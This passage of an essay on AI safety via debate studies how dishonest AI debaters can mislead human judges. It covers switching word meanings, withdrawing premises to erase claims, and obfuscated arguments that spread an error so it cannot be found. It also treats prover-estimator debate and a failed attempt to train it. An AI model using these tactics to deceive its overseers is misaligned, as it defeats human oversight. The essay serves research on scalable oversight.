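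"Resolve" works against an open reversal but not against the car seller, because his commitment store contains "the car has been checked" and nothing that contradicts it.

Hamblin also thought that conversation depends on presuming that words keep their meaning, much as courts presume that an accused person is innocent. Macagno (2011) argues in *The Presumptions of Meaning* that anyone who alleges a shift in meaning therefore has to give reasons. So a judge who takes "checked" in the same sense both times is not being careless, because listeners normally have to do this.

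According to Macagno, a shift in meaning is most dangerous when the listener does not suspect that a word has a second meaning. He gives an example of a shift that failed. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its military operations in Libya needed no authorisation because they were not "hostilities". On Macagno's analysis, the conclusion followed only if "hostilities" covered any act of warfare, but the premise was true only in a narrower sense that involved ground troops, sustained fighting and exchanges of fire. Members of Congress knew about the bombing and did not accept the narrower sense.

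Hamblin's rules let speakers withdraw statements as often as they like, which makes it hard to build an argument on anything they say. Krabbe describes someone who agrees that a witness is trustworthy, hears the conclusion that follows, and then says that perhaps the witness isn't trustworthy after all. But forbidding withdrawal would be worse, because a discussion succeeds only if one side gives up either its thesis or its doubts about the other side's thesis.

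*Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) sets out when speakers must keep their commitments and when they may withdraw them. Krabbe's paper summarises and extends its rules, which depend on the kind of commitment:

| Kind of commitment | Must the speaker defend it? | Can the speaker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes | Yes, but the argument that used it falls too |
| Free concession | No | Yes, without giving a reason, if the discussion is a permissive one |
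| Presumption, such as trust in a source both sides normally rely on | No | Yes, but only with a reason |
| Principle or axiom, something the speaker turns out to hold deeply or both sides agreed to build on | No | Not within the same discussion |

Someone who concedes a statement allows the other side to use it but does not have to prove it. Krabbe considers demanding proof of something an opponent has only conceded a subtle kind of straw man. The distinction would also help a debate judge, who could treat a conceded point as settled for this debate without taking the concession as evidence that it is true.

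If a speaker withdraws one premise of an argument, the premises that depended on it to support the conclusion are withdrawn too, along with any reasons offered for them. The conclusion stays on the record but needs a new argument. Independent arguments for the same conclusion survive, a correction Krabbe made after a comment from Chris Reed. If the speaker withdraws the main thesis, the discussion ends and the speaker loses.

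Listeners have obligations too. Someone who has accepted every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, must accept the conclusion or take back a premise. Taking one back may weaken one of their own arguments, so they have a reason to be careful about which premises they accept.

### Who has to say what a word means

*Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective* (van Laar, 2001) adds rules for ambiguity. A critic who complains that a sentence is unclear has to list the meanings it could have and word each of them clearly. This rule would have helped in the OpenAI debates, where dishonest debaters stalled by calling questions too vague to answer.

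The speaker then has to choose a meaning and restate the whole argument with the clearer wording. The restated claims replace the old ones in the speaker's commitment store. The speaker can also offer different wording if the critic has missed the intended meaning. The speaker may not use the original sentence again until the critic withdraws the complaint.

Van Laar distinguishes this complaint from an accusation of equivocation. A critic who accuses a speaker of equivocation must also predict that the argument will fail whichever meaning the speaker chooses. If the speaker restates the argument and wins, the critic has to withdraw the accusation. A critic who only wants clarity can use the milder complaint, which requires no prediction.

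Van Laar thinks a discussion can continue after someone first uses an ambiguous sentence. He compares this first use to a nasty tackle in football, which breaks the rules but is still part of the match. Repeating the sentence after the critic has shown that it is ambiguous is more like putting a second ball on the pitch, which is not part of the game.

Van Laar has good reason to be lenient, because people can equivocate by mistake. In one of his examples, taken from a Dutch court case, a man who had been drinking and had a suspended licence walked beside his car and pushed it towards a car park with the engine running. In a dialogue that van Laar partly invents, the man's lawyer argues that he was not driving and so should not be convicted. The judge replies that the man was not driving in the ordinary sense, but that the law uses the word in a wider sense. The argument fails on both readings,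 though the lawyer may honestly have expected the ordinary one to be enough.

Sometimes the speaker and critic disagree about whether a sentence can have a certain meaning. Van Laar imagines a machine that compares the proposed meanings with the language the two share. If the language rules out any of them, the critic has to withdraw the complaint. If the language doesn't settle the question, the critic's view prevails, because the speaker is supposed to persuade the critic in terms the critic understands.

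That choice suits two people trying to settle a disagreement, but in a debate each side is trying to persuade a third party, as Walton observes in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies*. A dishonest critic could use the doubtful cases to waste an honest opponent's space, so letting the judge decide them would be safer.

### The car seller's record

The dialogue below applies the rules to the car seller's argument. Whenever the seller gives a reason for a conclusion, the record also includes the unstated link between them, as van Laar's rules require.

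| Move | Seller's record after the move |
|---|---|
| 1. The seller says that the buyer needs no mechanic because the car has been checked. | No mechanic needed; the car has been checked; if the car has been checked, no mechanic needed |
| 2. The buyer accepts that a checked car needs no mechanic, but asks how the seller knows this one has been checked. | Unchanged |
| 3. The seller says that he looked it over with the engine running and found nothing wrong. | Adds: I looked it over; if I looked it over, the car has been checked |
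| 4. The buyer says that "checked" could mean "looked over" or "inspected to a mechanic's standard". | Unchanged, but the seller can no longer say "the car has been checked" |
| 5. The seller chooses "looked over" and restates his argument. | No mechanic needed; the car has been looked over, because I looked it over; **if the car has been looked over, no mechanic needed** |
| 6. The buyer asks why a car that has been looked over needs no mechanic. | Unchanged |
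| 7. The seller withdraws that link. | No mechanic needed |

*Author's illustration. It combines van Laar's rules on ambiguity with Walton and Krabbe's rules on withdrawal.*

The switch becomes visible at move 5. Until then, every line on the record looks reasonable, and no two lines contradict each other. The restated argument contains the line in bold, which few buyers would accept. The buyer agreed in move 2 that a checked car needs no mechanic, but he never agreed to the bold line, so he is free to challenge it.

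If the seller chose the strong reading, his record would include the claim that if he looked the car over with the engine running, somebody has inspected it to a mechanic's standard. The buyer could challenge that claim instead. If the seller used the weak wording for what he did and the strong wording for what makes a mechanic unnecessary, he would need an argument to connect them.

At move 7, the seller's whole argument fails because the link is withdrawn. He did look the car over, but this no longer supports his advice about the mechanic. That advice stays on the record, and he has to find a new reason for it or give it up. If he had also argued that an independent garage passed the car last week, that argument would still stand.

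To tell whether a debater has misled them, a judge would need a record of the claims the debater has withdrawn as well as those it still has to defend. Under Krabbe's rule, a speaker who withdraws one premise is also no longer committed to the premises linked to it, so that opponents don't waste time attacking an abandoned argument. But a dishonest debater could use the rule to get a false statement off the record by withdrawing a premise linked to it.

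The buyer also had to suspect the word "checked" and think of both of its meanings. The record makes the switch easier to demonstrate once someone suspects it. Krabbe and van Laar support their rules with reasoning and short example dialogues rather than experiments, so their papers do not show how much such a record would improve human judgment.

### What patent courts do about a "nose of wax"

Patent law has dealt with a version of the X1/X2 pattern for more than a century. A patent defines its invention in sentences called claims. An owner who sues a competitor usually has to show that a claim covers the competitor's product, which is easier if the claim is read broadly. The owner usually also has to defend the claim against the objection that it is invalid, perhaps because someone had already invented the same thing. That is easier if the claim is read narrowly. If owners could choose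 a different reading for each argument, they could win with a claim that would fail under any single reading.

Courts decide what a patent claim means before they rule on whether the patent is valid or infringed, which prevents its owner from changing the meaning between the two arguments. In *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc.* (2001), Judge Clevenger repeated the rule that nobody may twist a patent like a "nose of wax", one way to save it from earlier inventions and another way to catch a competitor. He was quoting a 1970 decision, which cited an 1886 Supreme Court case.

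Amazon's patent covered buying an item online with a "single action", such as one click. Barnes & Noble's customers could order with one click from a product's own page, but those starting from the menu page first had to click through to the product page. Whether this was a single action depended on whether the count started at the menu page or the product page. Barnes & Noble complained that the trial court had read the patent one way when comparing it with the company's website and another way when comparing it with earlier systems. The appeals court lifted the order against Barnes & Noble because the company had raised a substantial challenge to the patent's validity.

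A later case follows the X1/X2 pattern more closely. Data Engine owned patents on using notebook-style tabs to move between the pages of a spreadsheet. When Google argued that this was only an abstract idea, Data Engine replied that the invention applied specifically to three-dimensional spreadsheets, and in 2018 an appeals court upheld most of the disputed claims on that basis. To show that Google Sheets infringed those claims, Data Engine then argued that the words "three-dimensional spreadsheet" in the claim's introduction did not limit its scope.

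In *Data Engine Technologies LLC v. Google LLC*, Judge Stoll (2021) rejected this. Data Engine had relied on those words to save its patents, so it could not set them aside to prove infringement. The patents had survived Google's first challenge because they covered only three-dimensional spreadsheets, which meant they did not cover Google Sheets. A broader reading might have covered Google Sheets, but Data Engine would have lost the argument that saved the patents.

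The court took the meaning of "three-dimensional" from the record of the patent application. The inventors had distinguished their work from the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 by telling the Patent Office that a true three-dimensional spreadsheet defines a mathematical relation among cells on different pages. Data Engine argued that the inventors had not needed this statement to get their patent, but the court held the company to it because the public is entitled to rely on what applicants say.

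Patent courts make the owner commit to a reading before the decisive attack, as the dishonest debater must when the honest one always wins. They also have more time than a debate judge. The two companies asked for a definition of "three-dimensional spreadsheet" in 2015, then agreed that they didn't need one. Google asked again after the 2018 ruling, and the dispute over the phrase lasted until 2021. Even lawyers with a strong interest in the outcome did not see at first which words would matter, which supports Barnes's decision to give up on having debaters fix everything in advance.

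### Letting software keep the record

Software could do some of this work. The idea of giving programs rules for conversation is older than modern language models. *Using conversation policies to solve problems of ambiguity in argumentation* (2006) discusses the rules that software agents follow when they exchange information or negotiate, and the problems that ambiguity causes for them.

If the record shows which reasons support which conclusions, an ordinary program can work out exactly which conclusions lose their support when a speaker withdraws a claim. Somebody still has to do the harder work of identifying those connections, including the ones the speaker left unstated.

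Finding contradictions is harder because each statement has to be compared with every other. A debate with 40 recorded statements contains 780 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags 1% of the consistent pairs will raise about eight false alarms. A judge with ten minutes might spend most of that time dismissing them, or might learn to ignore the checker.

Even a perfect contradiction checker would miss the car seller's switch, as Hamblin's "resolve" would, so high accuracy at finding contradictions would be weak evidence that a system can find equivocation. A useful tracker would have to do what the buyer did in move 4. It would suggest possible meanings for an important word, substitute each one into every line where the word appears, and report if no single meaning makes all the lines acceptable. A language model could attempt this, which is the job of van Laar's imaginary machine, but it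 would need to judge reliably which readings are natural.

Researchers would also struggle to measure the tracker's accuracy on real debates. The people who labelled misleading language for Liang and colleagues barely agreed with one another, and people may also disagree about when a word has changed its meaning. A safer first test would use pairs of arguments that match except for a deliberate switch in meaning in one of them. Researchers would have to repeat the test after training the debaters, in case they had learned switches that the tracker misses.

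### What the rules cost honest debaters

A full record takes time to read. The seller's short argument put five statements on the record by move 3, and a real debate would contain many such arguments. The 2019 format minimizes reading by having the judge rule only on the last round, but equivocation often involves two passages from different rounds. The record would be more useful if the judge saw only the entries a debater quotes and could look up the rest.

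If debaters can question wording, they can also argue about it endlessly. *Ambiguity in argument* (van Laar, 2010) proposes ways for both sides to test whether a complaint about ambiguity is appropriate, so that they don't demand more precision than the argument needs. Van Laar's 2001 rules already discourage some abuse. A critic who has proposed a clearer wording may not later call that wording ambiguous, and the two sides may not run the same test of meaning twice. A debate could also charge a small amount for each complaint, like the payment for choosing the next dispute, and refund it if the judge finds that the ambiguity mattered.

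Strict records may do most harm by discouraging honest corrections. Under the 2018 rules, a debater who openly changes their answer loses. The 2019 judges looked for evidence that a debater had lied or misled them, and might easily have mistaken a correction for that. Patent law discourages openness in a similar way, since the court held Data Engine to a statement that may have gone further than necessary. This gives careful patent applicants a reason to explain as little as possible, but a debate judge who is new to a subject needs full explanations.

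Van Laar's 2010 proposal lets speakers correct their own ambiguous wording without waiting for a critic to object. In a debate, the judge would have no reason to penalize a correction made before the opponent chose what to attack, because the debater could not have tailored it to the attack. After the attack, the debater could still withdraw the claim, but would lose the argument that depended on it and could not give the claim a more convenient meaning.

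Walton and Krabbe suggest a way to combine the two approaches. In their main, permissive discussion, speakers can change their minds with a modest penalty. If one speaker refuses to accept a point that seems to follow from what they have already said, the other can demand a strict discussion of it, in which neither may withdraw anything except to end that discussion. A speaker who loses the strict discussion must accept the point, and can later withdraw it only by also withdrawing one of the concessions that led to it. A debate could likewise let both sides correct their claims freely while they set out their arguments, then hold them to their wording once they start to argue over a particular claim.

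## What fixing the claim does not solve

Suppose the car seller admits that "checked" meant a look with the engine running, and uses the word only in that sense. The buyer may still end up with a bad car. Fixing a claim stops a debater from changing it later, but it doesn't settle a vague question, reveal a fact nobody mentioned, locate an error in a very long argument, or show the judge what an exposed error proves.

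### Questions with no settled answer

A commenter on the OpenAI team's report gave the example "Are viruses alive?" One debater can say yes because viruses carry genes and evolve, and the other can say no because they cannot reproduce without a host cell. Both can define "alive" at the start and keep to their definitions. The judge then knows what each side means but still has no answer, because the debaters agree about every fact and the question does not define "alive."

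The commenter thinks people have dealt with this question by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no. A judge could similarly declare a tie, but the person who asked would learn very little. Ties also give a losing debater a reason to argue that the question is vague. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. A debater with a 10% chance of winning on the facts does better with that argument if it produces a tie more than 20% of the time. A tie also doesn't help someone who asks whether it is right to take action A or action B and has to do one of them, however vague the word "right" is.

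In *Debate update*, a follow-up to the OpenAI report, Barnes and Christiano have the judge decide which answer is better instead of which is true. They point out that "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, since France has no king. Under their rule, "viruses evolve, but only with the help of a host cell" can beat a plain yes or no.

Which answer is "better" depends on why someone is asking. A hospital cleaner might ask whether viruses are alive because he wonders if a contaminated table will get worse overnight. Bacteria can multiply on a damp table and viruses cannot, so "no" is the more useful answer for him. A student of evolution might learn more from "yes". The OpenAI researchers thought the original question would have to mean whatever the asker said when clarifying it, but they were unsure whether its meaning could include things the asker didn't know at the time.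 The cleaner may never have thought about how viruses reproduce, so the judge has to guess what he would have wanted, and a persuasive debater can influence that guess.

Experiments provide little evidence about vague questions because researchers try to exclude them. Even so, the OpenAI team found that several of its physics puzzles were vaguer than they looked. While constructing arguments for the wrong answers, the team realised that one of those answers was also fairly reasonable.

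### True claims that lead to the wrong answer

In the team's puzzle about the water level when an ice cube melts, suppose the cube contains 90 grams of ice, which take up about 100 cubic centimetres, and an air bubble of 20 cubic centimetres. A dishonest debater proposes to compare volumes. The cube takes up 120 cubic centimetres before melting, and afterwards there are 90 cubic centimetres of water and the air has gone. The debater concludes that the level must fall because the contents of the glass have shrunk by 30 cubic centimetres.

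The figures are right and no word changes its meaning. But the lost 30 cubic centimetres were above the surface. The floating cube displaces its own weight of water, 90 cubic centimetres, and the melted ice fills exactly that space, so the level stays the same. Questioning copies of the debater would not help, because they could all give the same correct figures.

The false step in the ice argument is the unstated assumption that if the contents shrink, the level falls. A full record would include this assumption, so an opponent could attack it. But arguments from evidence may have no false step. Suppose a seller says that his car is probably sound because it has had one owner, has done few miles and has a complete service history, and cars like that usually are sound. All of this is true, including the generalisation, but the car spent a night under water last winter. An opponent who only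 examines the seller's claims one by one has no opportunity to mention this, because it doesn't contradict any of them.

Having both sides write their opening cases at the same time helps here. The honest debater can put the flood in its own case instead of looking for a fault in the mileage, and the judge starts with two accounts of what matters. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had warned the team about imbalances between presenting a case and attacking one, which are well known in competitive policy debate.

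The judge still has to choose between the two accounts. Most people would see that a flood matters more than low mileage, but someone who has never studied floating objects may find it more natural to compare volumes than weights. Debate was supposed to spare the judge such broad comparisons by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

Letting debaters choose their own answers also creates problems. If two copies of one model answer simultaneously, they will often choose the same answer, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. If one answers first, it can take the best answer and leave the other to defend a worse one. A judge who knows the order could then ignore the arguments and side with whichever debater answered first. Researchers could ask again until the answers differ, hide the order from the judge, or assign answers to the debaters, as most experiments do.

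### When neither debater can find the flaw

A long argument need not take the judge long to assess. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the necessary reading at about 20 bits, and the judge could not manage with many fewer. If the answer can depend on any of the million bits, the judge has to be able to reach all of them. A judge who reads one bit at a time, and uses each bit to decide where to look next, can reach about a million (2²⁰) different places in 20 readings. Choosing places at random would reduce the number of readings by only about three.

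These are bits in a formal proof, and a person needs far more than one bit to understand a claim about icebergs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could read so little in debates between real language models. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that whoever attacks an argument can always tell the judge where the error is. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

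This happened to Barnes while she was playing both sides of a physics debate. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt water farther than another. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong and had a simpler argument about perpetual motion, but she could not find the flaw in the Bernoulli argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

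A counting example from the OpenAI team shows how a debater can hide an error by spreading it out. In the original debate about primes, Bob can count the primes in each half of the range and attack a wrong count. Suppose instead that both debaters can count exactly only in ranges of about 1,000 numbers and must estimate the count in longer ones. They also know that there are 78,498 primes below a million. Alice claims there are 78,506, eight too many.

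1. Alice estimates the number of primes in each half of the range. Her estimates don't add up to 78,506, so she adjusts both by the same amount until they do. On average, each half is now four too high.
2. Bob knows that the total is wrong, but his own estimates are too rough to reveal an error of four. He has to pick a half at random.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, so that each quarter is about two too high, and they continue.
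4. After ten splits, they reach a range of just under 1,000 numbers, which both can count. By now Alice's figure is probably correct.

Ten splits divide the original range into 1,024 smaller ones. If Alice's estimates are good, only about eight of these contain an error, so Bob has less than a 1% chance of ending up in a range with an error. Alice can state exact figures and stick to them, so cross-examination has no contradiction to expose.

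Barnes and Christiano also describe a way to build such arguments in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed so many false statements that it can easily support a false conclusion. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they studied.

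A judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects an error but can't find it, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although a quick test shows it is not prime. An honest debater can prove the test is reliable. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof about the test must also contain a mistake.

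Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge could cope with this case, because it may be possible to explain that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The judge had less basis for a decision in the physics debates. In their examples of honest arguments, about 30 questions covered less than half of the structure. Where the two sides reached claims small enough to judge, their largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to expect.

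They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it fail. Cross-examination does not remove this limit, because the result that it extends debate to NEXP assumes unlimited computing power.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a form of debate in which the honest side can win without finding the error. It gives the debaters different jobs:

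1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that subclaim.
4. Alice scores points if Bob's estimates in one round don't fit his estimate from the round before, and the mismatch is in the direction she predicted. She loses points if it is in the other direction.
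5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Suppose one of the ten subclaims in Alice's argument is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the next round is the last, Alice can pick a subclaim and say that his estimate is too low. She gains 0.1 points if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, unless she knows better than Bob which subclaims are true.

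Bob could also lie about a true claim. But he would then have to keep lying until the human judged the last claim, or switch to honest estimates that don't fit his earlier ones. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice wins more at that point than she has lost in all the earlier rounds.

Bob's doubts can also defeat some true arguments. If Alice needs 100 steps to be correct, Bob can say that exactly one of them is wrong and that it could be any of them. Each step is then 99% likely to be true, but the argument is certain to fail. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its guarantee that an honest prover wins to stable arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for any small probability ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε when each subclaim has at most a probability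 ε of being wrong. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certain to fail.

Their example of a stable argument concerns a drug that two-thirds of published studies have found effective. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. In the worst case, a random quarter of the favourable studies is always wrong, so each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority disappears every time. This gives a ρ of 1/0.25, or 4.

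The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about a million if ρ is 100. The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the project later, found the error and corrected the definition.

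If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. But Bob can still beat her false arguments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Barnes, commenting on the 2025 version, admired the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples she and Christiano had published. She noted that the method rules out any argument in which every step must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

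Bob's estimates also require a lot of computing. The proven upper bound on that computing grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The method still relies on the human who judges the last claim. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always found positively worded claims more probable. Alice could then word her claims so that Bob had to either disagree with the judge or be inconsistent. Irving replied that systematic human error is a big issue and could break the method. A word that judges regularly misunderstand could have the same effect.

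*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models in this kind of debate. Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY and started with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, as both prover and estimator. Larger models decided whether the final claims were true. The estimator was updated after every round of training and the prover after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover's current strategy.

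Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative while its behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a published transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

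Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from this kind of training. They do not regard the result as a refutation, and their experiment cannot show whether the cause was such a mismatch or the weakness of the models. If the prover cannot break a claim into relevant parts, the experiment does not test whether the scoring works. They also trained the estimator on the correct answers to subclaims, which would not be available in a debate about something people cannot check. The experiment included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it does not show whether prover-estimator debate would defeat them.

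### What a caught contradiction proves

Even when Alice finds two statements by Bob that contradict each other, the judge may learn little about whose answer is right. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, suppose they contradict themselves in 60% of debates when their answer is wrong and in 50% when it is right. A judge who starts undecided and learns only that Bob contradicted himself should then think Bob's answer is about 55% likely to be wrong (0.6 / 1.1). If debaters with the right answer contradicted themselves in only 2% of debates, Bob's answer would be about 97% likely to be wrong (0.6 / 0.62).

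A judge who votes for whichever answer seems more probable therefore gives debaters little reward for exposing contradictions just when they need to learn how. The same judge can also cause problems late in training. If one debater answers first and is nearly always right, the judge can reasonably treat a contradiction in that debater's argument as a slip that doesn't affect the answer.

A debater whom the judge already trusts has no reason to make its argument easy to check. Suppose the task is to add up a long list for a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Alice says the total is 92, and the judge trusts her because she answered first. If she also gives a subtotal for each half of the list, she gains nothing and gives her opponent, Bob, something to attack.

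Defenders of debate can reply that a judging rule only needs to make honesty the winning strategy, even if it isn't a sensible way to decide what to believe. The OpenAI team's judges punished clear lies because they assumed that one side was completely honest, an assumption that will often be false early in training. But if an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, whatever the judge does when both sides lie. Training may still have trouble reaching that strategy.

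Judges also need a rule for claims that nobody challenges. One proposal works backwards from the end of the debate. When no rounds are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If rounds remain, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every unchallenged claim in a debate one round shorter. It is still unclear how much a judge can safely infer from this in a long debate.

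A rule that produces honest debaters may still give the wrong verdict in a particular debate. A debater with the right answer can contradict itself on a minor point and lose. If debaters choose their own answers, both may be wrong, and exposing Bob's contradiction does not support Alice's answer.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring system that reduces the penalty for admitting a mistake. A debater loses two points when its opponent refutes its argument, and the opponent gains one. If conceding loses no further points, a debater should concede whenever it expects a refutation more than a third of the time. The scores add up over the whole debate, so a debater that has already been dishonest still does better if it stops being dishonest. For this to work, the debate must be likely enough to continue after each argument, because nobody can refute a false argument made on the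 last turn.
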